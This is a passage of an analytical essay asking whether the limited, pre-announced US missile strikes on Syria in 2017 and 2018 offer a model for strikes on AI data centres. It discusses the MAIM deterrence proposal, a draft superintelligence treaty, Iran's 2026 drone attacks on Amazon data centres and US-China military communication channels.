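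Earlier events gave more reason to doubt American assurances of limited aims. In 2003 the United States and Britain persuaded Gaddafi to give up his nuclear programme, partly by assuring him that he would not be the next Saddam Hussein. Eight years later, as Pauly recounts, their air power helped to topple him.

China, North Korea's patron, did not believe American promises of restraint and went to war in 1950. American forces had crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea that October. Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen, who argued that the crossing convinced Mao that war with the Americans was inevitable and led him to dismiss their later promises. The advance towards China was much stronger evidence of American intentions than anything Washington could say. In Syria, American actions and most American statements at least both suggested limited aims.

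### Other reasons for Russia to hold back

Russia may have done what Gerasimov had said it would do. On this account, Russian crews held their fire in 2018 because the strike endangered no Russian servicemen. They would have needed to know where the missiles were going, but Washington's plans for the following week would have mattered little. The Moscow Times reported that Lavrov afterwards judged the strike by whether it had crossed Russia's red lines, which fits this explanation well.

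This explanation is less complete for 2017, a year before Gerasimov made his threat. Konashenkov's earlier warning had covered Syrian troops too, yet Russian crews did not fire on the missiles that hit Shayrat, though these were probably out of reach. The explanation also leaves open why Gerasimov promised Assad so little. He may have expected the Americans to leave Assad in power. If so, his view of their aims had shaped the threat before the 2018 strike began. Or he may have known that Russia could not protect more than its own people.

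Russia was the weaker side in Syria. Weiss and Ng write that American forces could have destroyed its air defences there at any time, and that neither side wanted a direct fight. They quote the Israeli strategist Dmitry Adamsky, who thought the Kremlin kept tensions high enough to make itself indispensable but not so high that escalation would endanger its own interests. Moscow was also reluctant to escalate fully over Israeli attacks on Iranian forces or its disputes with Turkey over northern Syria. Israel bombed Syria repeatedly for years and Russia mostly tolerated it, which is evidence against the view that limiting the American strikes to a single salvo was decisive, although Israel was not trying to remove Assad.

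Russia responded cautiously even after Russians died. It did not attack coalition aircraft after Turkey shot down its Su-24, it disowned the Russians killed at the Conoco plant, and it responded to the loss of the Il-20 by sending Syria air defence missiles. Trust in a promise of limited aims is not a plausible explanation for these responses.

But weakness does not always make a state cautious. A small force that expects to be destroyed may decide to shoot while it still can, which is why Schelling worried about opponents who think an attack is coming anyway. Russia also took risks in Syria, including the night strike near coalition advisers in September 2017. And it had nuclear weapons, so the Americans could not judge its strength by its small force in Syria. On the night of the 2018 strike, a reporter asked whether the 2,000 American troops in Syria had taken extra precautions against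 a Russian response. Dunford said their commander had made adjustments, so the Pentagon evidently did not want to rely on Russia believing its assurances.

Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, found that assurances are necessary only when there would be a war without them. To apply this to Syria, let *p* be Russia's estimate of the chance of a wider campaign, *V* the value to Russia of fighting to stop one, and *C* the harm to Russia from fighting the United States. Ignoring everything else, Russia should fight only if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*.

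Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *V* is 100 and *C* is 20. Russia should then fight if it puts the chance of a wider campaign above 20%. The telephone call in the earlier example lowers Russia's estimate from 30% to 12.5%, so it prevents a war. If *C* is 150, Russia should stay out even if it is certain that the Americans mean to overthrow Assad. The call then doesn't change Russia's decision, though it may save a few Russian lives. In both cases, an outside observer sees an American warning followed by Russian restraint.

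### What would settle it

The three explanations disagree about situations that did not arise.

| Situation | If beliefs about US aims decided it | If Gerasimov's condition decided it | If weakness decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited strike, no Russians hurt (2017 and 2018) | Russia holds fire | Russia holds fire | Russia holds fire |
| Limited strike that kills Russian servicemen | Russia probably protests | Russia shoots back | Russia protests |
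| Open campaign to overthrow Assad, no Russians hurt | Russia fights or sends reinforcements | Russia holds fire | Russia holds fire |

The Conoco battle and the loss of the Il-20 nearly fit the middle row, but Moscow disowned the men at the plant, and a Syrian missile hit the plane. The fall of Assad in December 2024 is also a weak test. Russia did not send enough forces to save him, but the attackers were Syrian rebels and most of Russia's army was busy in Ukraine.

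Russian documents would be more useful. Standing orders telling crews to fire only if missiles threatened Russians would support the explanation based on Gerasimov's condition, especially if commanders had issued them before any American call. Evidence that Moscow had prepared to defend Assad, then lowered the alert after the 2017 warning or Mattis's 2018 briefing, would suggest that beliefs about American aims mattered more. A General Staff paper concluding that Russia would lose its whole force in Syria within days would support the explanation based on Russian weakness. These explanations are compatible, because a weak country has good reason to make a narrow threat and to welcome evidence that it will not have to do more. The same archive could therefore contain evidence for several of them.

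For now, Gerasimov's condition and Russian weakness together explain Russia's decision not to fire at the missiles at least as well as belief in American assurances does. Belief more plausibly explains why Moscow did not rush in reinforcements to save Assad in the following days, though it could have. By then it could see what the Americans had spared and that they had stopped.

Two strikes are too few to show how risky the method is. If strikes like these led to fighting with Russia half the time, two in a row would still avoid it one time in four. If the risk were 10% per strike, two in a row would avoid fighting 81% of the time, but a government that carried out ten would have about a 65% chance of at least one fight. Anyone who wants to use the Syrian method repeatedly, whether against airfields or AI data centres, would need to know which of these risks is closer to the truth. The two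 strikes were also not independent trials. The same American president and defence secretary ordered both against Syria, Russia's client, and by the second strike the Russians had seen how the first one ended.

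## Plans to strike AI data centres and the attacks of March 2026

The data centres that train the most advanced AI models hold tens of thousands of specialised chips, use as much electricity as a town and cost billions of dollars. They are easy to find and can't be moved, so a state with good cruise missiles could disable one. Some strategists want to keep the option of striking them because of what a rival might build there.

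Their concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person. AI systems already help to write the software for their successors. If they did all AI research themselves, progress might speed up so much that one country gained a military lead its rivals could never close, or nobody could control the result. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take this possibility seriously but note that sceptics expect procurement and production to slow everything down. A government that expected such rapid progress might think a small attack now was safer than waiting.

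An attacker would aim at the chips because AI models need them both to train and to run. The engineers' knowledge would probably survive, and so would the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since the owner can keep copies elsewhere. Bombing a data centre would therefore delay the owner's work, and the owner could shorten the delay by taking over chips from other uses.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

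The best-known plan of this kind dates from March 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. It called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

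MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would disable its rival's AI project before the project could threaten it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of increasingly serious steps. A worried state would start by spying on its rival's project, then secretly sabotage training runs, then openly use cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply. Physical attack, which they call "likely unnecessary", comes late on the ladder. Above it is wider conflict, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. They say they are not advocating attacks and that states would have these incentives even if nobody wrote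 them down.

They also propose ways to keep a crisis from escalating. States should explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that a rival does not mistake a lower step for the start of a war. They should build better cyberweapons, so that they need missiles less, and put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial AI and let inspectors, perhaps helped by AI, check which is which.

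### The critics and the replies

Jason Ross Arnold objected in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state can't deter or sabotage a project it can't see. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the software running in it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that even specialists' tests of what a model can do are often wrong. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

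Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but say it comes from any race to superintelligence and is not specific to MAIM. This is only partly convincing. Poor intelligence would be dangerous in any race, but it matters more if governments have already agreed that what they think they see could justify an attack. Their better point is that inspections would improve the intelligence, though a rival would have to let the inspectors in.

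Other critics asked what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the trigger would be a "recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. David Abecassis objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that inspections would let states set earlier thresholds.

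Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has tested where that line is. But a vague trigger does little to reassure a rival whose work is harmless. If all other communication fails, Hendrycks and Khoja write, a state can use early sabotage to signal that its rival has crossed a line. That would be risky, because engineers might mistake the first secret sabotage for an ordinary software fault.

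Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, questioned whether the threat would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is stopped by an attack. If sabotage works 80% of the time, a state that carries on still has a 20% chance of getting superintelligence, compared with no chance if it stops.

This objection is strong if the project is all that matters, but a missile would also destroy the building and the chips. A state that stopped voluntarily could keep both for medical research or online services. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection differently. They argue that the threat is useful even if it fails to deter, because the rival has to spend money on protection and may choose less risky methods. They add that a rival that ignores every warning will have shown its intentions, so other states could consider "sober next steps".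 These would presumably be a physical attack or something worse.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that MAIM could match nuclear deterrence, partly because a victim may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this doesn't matter, since MAIM relies on disabling the project, not on retaliation. That is true for the attacker, but the victim would still want to retaliate and might pick the wrong country.

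Better security could also make MAIM more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), generally prefer mutual deterrence to an all-out race, because it slows both sides down. But they warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, "a dangerously unstable situation". And if developers can eventually advance without big data centres by spreading training over many smaller sites, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, a missile aimed at one building would achieve little.

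Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. But many defences against foreign sabotage also prevent theft of the model weights, so a company that left its laboratory open to sabotage for the sake of stability would also leave it open to theft, including by terrorists.

The RAND critics also called MAIM "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this description better fits the state that is seeking dominance, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. Each state would say this about the other. It is also unclear whether China is seeking dominance through AI. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into a race.

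### Treaty rules for a strike

MAIM has no rules for announcing an attack. The most detailed set of such rules is in a draft treaty by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to ban superintelligence. They posted it on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article XII of the treaty would allow "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware, against anyone trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council would have to come first.

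The attacker would have to publish a statement explaining the action's protective purpose, naming the activities and assets targeted, and promising to stop once stated conditions were met. The article forbids using an attack as a pretext for regime change, taking territory or extracting resources. Other treaty members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, and a council would review each action afterwards.

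These limits are much clearer than those the United States gave for either of its strikes on Syria, but the draft has some gaps. The statement is due when the attack begins "or as soon as security permits", so the attacker need not warn anyone beforehand, even the people in the building. The attacker also decides whether the evidence is good enough, and the council can object only later. The article also allows attacks on countries outside the treaty, which would not have promised to respond with restraint.

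The notes in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, say that a separate process for settling disputes is meant to minimise unnecessary attacks. A fuller version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes narrowly targeted air strikes as a last resort and gives more attention to making them unnecessary. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for any large training run. Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a leading Nvidia chip of 2023, then costing about $30,000 each) would go into a declared site that inspectors could visit.

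Gathering the chips together would also make them easier to destroy if a country cheated, which the notes to the draft present as an advantage. According to an estimate in the notes, intelligence services could probably already find undeclared clusters equivalent to about 10,000 H100s.

Unlike Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, the drafters chose not to ask that data centres be located far from cities. They reasoned that many are already near cities and that an attacker could probably shut one down without much harm to its surroundings. The attacks in the Gulf a few months later cast some doubt on the second reason.

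### The attacks of 1 March 2026

Iran was the first country to attack commercial data centres in a war, but it had other reasons for doing so. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets that day, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026). Iran immediately fired hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries, some of which had American bases.

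Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The drones started fires and cut the power, and the firefighting caused further damage, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Banking and food delivery apps stopped working. The sites were still not running normally on 11 March, and Amazon told customers to move their data to other regions.

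A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was probably not hit directly. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. According to Just Security, the drone might have narrowly missed the data centre or been aimed at something else. Iran's attacks in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a big target, so Iran very likely meant to hit the two data centres in the UAE.

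There is no public sign that Iran warned Amazon, the UAE or the United States before the drones arrived.

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked to "identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Just Security points out that this reverses the order required by the laws of war. An attacker must establish that a building is a military target before hitting it, and must treat it as civilian if in doubt.

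Iran had some grounds for suspicion. The American military buys cloud computing from Amazon, and news organisations reported that the military had used Claude, an AI model that runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran (Fortune, 2026). But nobody has shown publicly that any military was using these buildings. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps its classified and sensitive work for the American government inside the United States.

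RUSI offers three more plausible motives: Iran wanted to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, to affect or learn about military computing, and to make ordinary people feel the war. None of these involves slowing AI development. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, comes closest to disagreeing. He thinks Iran wanted to create hesitation about the UAE's plans for AI, but even then the aim was to damage a business partnership between Iran's enemies. The attacks therefore tell us little about how a government would respond to a strike meant to stop superintelligence.

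### Iran's target lists

On 11 March a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah was attacked. It held salary records for the Revolutionary Guards and the Iranian army, and the attack disrupted their pay, according to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS did not say who carried out the attack, but the United States and Israel were bombing Iran at the time, and by then both sides' financial computers had become targets.

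The same day, Tasnim, a news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, published a list of 29 technology sites under the title "Iran's New Targets". Another list came out on 31 March or 1 April. Most of the detail on it comes from a newsletter, Memorandum, which gives the later date.

| Date in 2026 | Attack or threat | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drone attacks | Two AWS sites in the UAE hit, one in Bahrain damaged |
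| 11 March | Tasnim's list | 29 sites of seven American companies in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE |
| 31 March or 1 April | Revolutionary Guards' list | 18 companies, including Apple, Meta and the Emirati AI firm G42 |
| 3 April | Video by a spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari | The Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi |

A published list can limit a threat if the attacker names a few sites, hits only those and says what would make it stop, because everyone else then has a little less to fear. Tasnim's list was limited in one of these ways, in that it named 29 particular sites: six for IBM, five each for Amazon and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. A company could have checked the list for its buildings and moved its staff and data.

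In every other respect, the lists extended the threat. In a month, Iran went from attacking one company's buildings to threatening seven companies, and then 18. The second list named companies instead of sites, so an Apple employee in Dubai could not tell which building to avoid. It also coincided with reports of another strike on an AWS site in Bahrain. In CSIS's and Memorandum's accounts, Iran did not say what the companies could do to get off either list, or promise not to attack other companies.

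The second list did warn employees to evacuate, which may have saved lives if they took it seriously. The warning was also an easy way to close offices without firing anything. An evacuation warning shows that the attacker would rather not kill office workers, but it doesn't show how many buildings the attacker means to hit.

Iran probably wanted the lists to be broad. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026) that Iran was showing how many ways it had to make fighting it more damaging for its opponents. Threatening 18 companies shows this better than threatening two buildings would.

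### After the attacks

The Gulf's AI plans continued after the attacks. A week after the first one, the investment firm Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead, according to MEPEI, a research institute that studies the region. Soliman judged in May that Iran had failed to scare investors away. But Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked at an Axios event who would insure a $20 billion facility that "a $5,000 drone" could take out.

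The United States was also slow to say how it would respond to attacks on its companies' data centres. Emily Harding of CSIS proposed treating an attack on critical American companies as an attack on the country, and meeting the first such attack with "decisive force". In July, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still called the lack of a clear American strategy for deterring attacks on data centres a significant gap.

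The idea of striking data centres to stop AI came up again in August, this time against China. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that American officials simulate a crisis to work out when and how they might try to keep China from building AGI. The recommendation did not mention bombing, but at an online event in early September Stokes said that agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) was among many reports of his remarks. According to Yam News' *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), Stokes conceded that such a strike could drag the two countries into full-scale war, and the arms analyst William Hartung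 called the idea extremely reckless.

The most forceful Chinese response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper Global Times, who stressed that he was writing as a private citizen. Hu (2026), in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, said the report openly promoted strikes, which overstated what it recommended. He wanted China to treat any strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and to hit American bases and data centres in Asia, then targets in the United States. He said his aim was to deter the Americans from starting a war.

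Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, which was then preparing for its first formal talks with Washington on AI safety. But his proposal suggests that a Chinese audience might pay little attention to the word "limited". He proposed fitting intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads for the attack on the American mainland. American radar crews would see the missiles coming but could not tell that the warheads were not nuclear.

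## Whether the Syrian method would work for strikes on AI data centres

The missiles that hit Shayrat and Barzeh destroyed Syrian aircraft and laboratories but nothing of Russia's, so Russia only had to decide how much Syria's losses mattered to it. If the United States fired missiles at a data centre in China, or China at one in the United States, the government that received the warning would also lose the building.

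In Syria, the United States promised Russia that it would not hit Russians and that its aims were limited. If it fired missiles at a data centre in China, it could not promise China that it would not hit Chinese people. It could only promise to stop after one building, and Russia had more trouble believing the promise of limited aims than the promise not to hit Russians.

Most of the likely reasons for Russian restraint would also be absent. Gerasimov had threatened to shoot only if Russian servicemen were in danger, but a strike on Chinese soil would meet almost any similar condition China might set. Russia was also weak in Syria, where it had a few dozen aircraft far from home, whereas China would be defending its own territory with all its forces. The remaining explanation, that Moscow believed American aims were limited, was the least convincing. We can therefore learn very little from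 the two Syrian strikes about what would follow a strike on a rival's own territory.

### Three places a data centre might be

A rival's machines may be in another country. *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that a data centre can serve an army from anywhere, so a country at war might want to bomb one in a neutral state. According to Just Security, an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, until Microsoft cut off its access in October 2025. To destroy those recordings, an enemy of Israel would have had to attack the Netherlands, which is a NATO member.

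If the data centre were in a third country, the attacker would have to reassure both the host government and the rival. The host would suffer an attack on its territory and perhaps the deaths of its citizens, even if it had no part in the rival's project. According to Just Security's legal analysis, Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which started on 28 February 2026, put Iran in an armed conflict with both countries, regardless of its quarrel with the United States. The rival would lose only the use of some machines, which it might not own.

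In some third countries, the United States can regulate access to data centres instead of striking them. In November 2026 its Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a regulation can cut a rival off from the chips, the United States has little reason to bomb them, but this works only where the chips' owners obey American rules.

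The closest match to Syria would be a client state building its own dangerous AI system under the protection of a larger power. The attacker could tell the patron that it would spare the patron's people and property, and the patron could stay out of the conflict.

| | Rival's own territory | Third country hosting the rival's machines | Client with its own project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom would the attacker warn? | The victim | The host and the rival | The patron |
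| What would they lose? | People, machines and the safety of their own territory | The host: people and buildings. The rival: computing | Perhaps some staff or investment |
| Could the attacker promise not to hit them? | No | Not the host | Yes, if the patron's staff are elsewhere |
| Nearest precedent | None in Syria | Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf | The strikes of 2017 and 2018 |

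The Syrian method suits strikes on client states, but the most advanced AI projects are in the United States and China, and neither is a client of another country. The method therefore fits best in countries with less advanced projects, where a strike would matter least. That could change if a smaller state obtained enough chips and a stolen copy of a leading model. Even then, its patron might have more at stake than Russia did in Syria. Russia had no use for Assad's sarin, but a patron might be renting half of its client's chips for its own use.

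### An hour's notice

The warning before the Shayrat strike gave the Syrians time to fly some of their jets away. How much a similar warning would undermine an attack on a data centre depends on whether the attacker wants to destroy the trained model or the machines.

A model with 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, at one byte per parameter. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second can send it to another city in 160 seconds. Real links rarely run at full speed, but even at 4.5 gigabits per second the transfer would take just under an hour. An engineer could also copy the model to a portable drive and carry it out.

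A half-trained model takes up more space because engineers need various running totals, as well as the weights, to resume training. With one common training method, the total is roughly 14 bytes per parameter, or 28 terabytes for this model, which would take about 37 minutes to send over the faster link. Ten minutes' warning would therefore be enough to save a finished model but might not be enough for an unfinished one.

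A warning would matter only if the owner had no copy of the model elsewhere. Machines break down often during long training runs, so engineers regularly save copies of the model, and a careful owner would store some of them at another site. An attack meant to deny a rival its trained model would fail if the rival had an hour's warning, and probably even if it had none.

The machines are much harder to move. One of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which went on sale in the mid-2020s, holds 72 chips, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and is connected to liquid-cooling pipes. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would have almost 1,400 racks, weighing about 1,900 tonnes in total. If twenty crews were standing by with lorries, and each could disconnect and load a rack in half an hour, they would save 40 racks in an hour, or less than 3% of the chips. Pulling out the trays that hold the chips would be faster,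 but most of the chips would still be there when the missiles arrived.

So an attacker that only wants to destroy hardware could give an hour's notice without losing much of its target. But while Russian air defence crews held their fire after the American warnings in Syria, Chinese crews would use the hour to prepare to shoot down the missiles, and their commanders might attack the ships or aircraft that were about to fire.

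This changes how much the other side could learn from a warning. In the earlier invented example for Syria, 90% of attackers with limited aims gave a warning, and so did 30% of those with wider aims. Suppose that against a well-defended rival these figures fall to 10% and 2%, because hardly any attacker wants to alert the air defences. A warning would then cut the rival's estimate of the chance of a wider war from 30% to about 8%. But 924 of every 1,000 attacks would come without a warning, and silence would raise the estimate only to 32%, so the rival would usually learn little about the attacker's aims.

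The government being struck would badly need some warning, because radar crews can't see whether a missile is carrying a nuclear warhead. In April 2018, Russian officers didn't have to worry about a nuclear strike on their own cities. A compromise would be to telephone at the moment of launch. The missiles fired at Shayrat were in the air for about an hour, which would leave time to name the building and say that the warheads were conventional. The other government would have to decide within that hour whether to believe the call.

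### Why one salvo would seldom be enough

The attack on Shayrat was meant as punishment, so it had achieved its purpose once the missiles landed. Most proposals for striking data centres aim instead to delay a project, and the owner would start making up the lost time on the day of the strike.

Suppose a rival has ten equal data centres and uses three of them for a project that its enemies fear. If a missile strike destroyed one of the three, the project would lose a third of its computing, but only until the rival took over a data centre that was running commercial services and moved the work there. If the project needs the equivalent of three data centres, the attacker would have to destroy eight of the ten to stop it until the rival could rebuild, and no government would see that as a small strike.

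The attacker could also strike again each time the owner rebuilt. If rebuilding took a year and the attacker wanted five years of delay, it would need about five strikes. At a 10% risk of war per strike, the chance of at least one war would be 41%. The risk per strike might well be higher than 10% if the missiles landed on the rival's own territory.

Making further strikes depend on the target's behaviour, which is the usual way to reconcile a threat with a promise, would not work well for data centres either. After both Syrian strikes, the Americans said that they would attack again only if Assad used chemical weapons again. Assad could comply by not using a weapon that he had already agreed to give up. The owner of a bombed data centre would have to refrain from rebuilding it, and perhaps from using its other data centres in certain ways. Few governments would accept that, and the attacker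 would have trouble checking whether they had complied.

A single strike might still buy time. If a government thought a rival was weeks from losing control of an AI system, it might attack once to interrupt the work and then offer to negotiate. It could honestly say that it planned no more attacks. But it would have to accept that the work might soon resume, and a government frightened enough to bomb another great power would find that hard.

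### One building with many users

Unlike the strikes on Syria, Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres cut people off from a banking app. One company may keep records for a hospital, a shipping firm and an air force in the same building. Just Security notes that a physical attack is unlikely to damage one server without affecting others nearby, especially if it starts a fire.

It would be harder for China to believe that a US strike had limited aims if the data centre had military users. Destroying a data centre that the Chinese army relied on to sort its satellite pictures would leave that army partly blind. Chinese commanders would have to consider that an attack on their forces might come next, perhaps over Taiwan, because an attacker planning a war would also want to blind them first. The choice of target wouldn't help them tell a limited strike from the start of a war.

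Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that greater openness between states could help an attacker spare data centres that only run consumer services. This would work best if companies trained their most advanced models at separate sites. A remote data centre used only to train one model would be a fairly narrow target, a bit like the laboratories at Barzeh. But companies have a commercial reason to keep their chips in use, so a data centre used to train a model in spring could be used to answer customers' questions by summer.

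The law of war would make it harder for an attacker to reassure the enemy. Under the rules that Just Security describes, an attacker may hit a data centre only if the centre contributes to military action, or will do so, and if destroying it gives a definite military advantage. It is not enough that the centre once trained a model that the army now uses. To justify the strike, the attacker would therefore have to argue that the centre was serving the enemy's armed forces, or was about to. It would be hard to argue this convincingly while also telling the enemy that the attacker cared only about superintelligence and had no interest in weakening those forces.

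### No agreed offence

Syria had agreed, with Russia's support, to give up its chemical weapons. Moscow later denied that Assad had gassed anyone, but it never claimed that he had a right to. This made the American purpose easier to understand, because even a Russian officer who disbelieved the evidence could see which act the Americans were punishing and what might lead them to strike again.

No such rule exists for training AI models. The closest thing to a shared American and Chinese rule dates from November 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quoted him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The agreement covers how armies use AI, so either country could train a superintelligence without breaking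 it.

A government that bombed a data centre would therefore punish its rival for breaking a rule the rival had never accepted. It would also usually act before any harm had happened, whereas both strikes on Syria followed a chemical attack.

The evidence would also be harder to show to others. The chemical attacks in Syria left bodies, contaminated soil and gas cylinders, and inspectors still needed almost five years to name those responsible for the Douma attack. An attacker's evidence about a training run might consist of intercepted messages and a guess about what the model could do, and the attacker might not be able to publish the messages without losing its source.

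A treaty could fill this gap. The draft by Yudkowsky and Soares would define the forbidden activity and set out what members could expect if they ignored the ban. Without a similar treaty, the United States and China would each have to guess which activities would lead the other to strike.

### Telephone lines between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese militaries have several ways to talk, but there is no sign that they use any of them nearly as often as the Americans and Russians used their line in Syria.

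| Channel | Who talks | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Defence telephone link | Defence ministers and top officers | Used successfully in autumn 2020; China refused a call in February 2023 |
| Regional commanders | The American commander in the Pacific and Chinese counterparts | Video call in September 2024, then a gap until a meeting in September 2026 |
| Crisis communication working group | A Pentagon official and a Chinese senior colonel | Fourth meeting in November 2026 |
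| Maritime security talks | Officials of the two militaries | Met in Shanghai in April 2025 and November 2026 |
| AI incident channel | Not announced | Agreed in September 2026 |

The defence telephone link is the most obvious choice for a warning about a strike, but it has a mixed record. In autumn 2020 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not start a crisis with China before the presidential election, according to an article in War on the Rocks. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Americans had understood that the link existed for this sort of incident. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) recounts that the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call within hours, but China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe,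 declined the call.

China has cut off contact in more serious crises too. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) lists the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996, NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. The Belgrade bombing is the most worrying precedent because China suspended the channels through which the Americans could have explained why their bombs hit the embassy, which Washington said was a mistake.

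Russia apparently kept answering American calls after the Shayrat strike, perhaps because its pilots were flying in the same crowded airspace as American ones. China has no comparable daily need to talk to the American military, so it has less to lose by refusing a call.

Relations between the American and Chinese militaries improved in 2026. In September the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo, met Yang Zhibin, according to Sing Tao Daily. Yang commands China's Eastern Theatre, the forces facing Taiwan. Militarnyi's *USA and China Resumed Command-Level Military Contacts After Two-Year Hiatus* reports that the meeting was the first contact at that level in two years. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States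 reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

The working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reported that the two delegations discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. According to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), the Chinese defence ministry said they had also discussed avoiding miscalculation. Neither account mentioned a signed memorandum.

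Of the talks between the American and Chinese militaries, the maritime talks are the most similar to the arrangement in Syria. In Shanghai in November, the two militaries reviewed how well they had followed their rules for safe encounters between ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). These rules deal with much the same problem as the American and Russian memorandum of 2015. But they are meant to prevent collisions in places like the South China Sea, and would not help officers in Beijing after a strike had destroyed a data centre.

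The improvement may be limited. Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, wrote in an October 2025 article quoted by The Watch that China had "resisted establishing and codifying even basic rules of the road". Paul Buchanan, a security analyst, told Stars and Stripes (2026) that better military contacts did not mean the rivalry was ending. No crisis has yet tested the new arrangements.

The channel for AI incidents is less relevant than it sounds. Bessent said it was meant to let each side alert the other to serious incidents, as part of a dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds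 Remain Unclear*. If the channel works, it may be more useful for preventing a strike than for announcing one. A government worried by a rival's training run could ask about it, and a government that had lost control of a model could say so before its rival assumed something worse.

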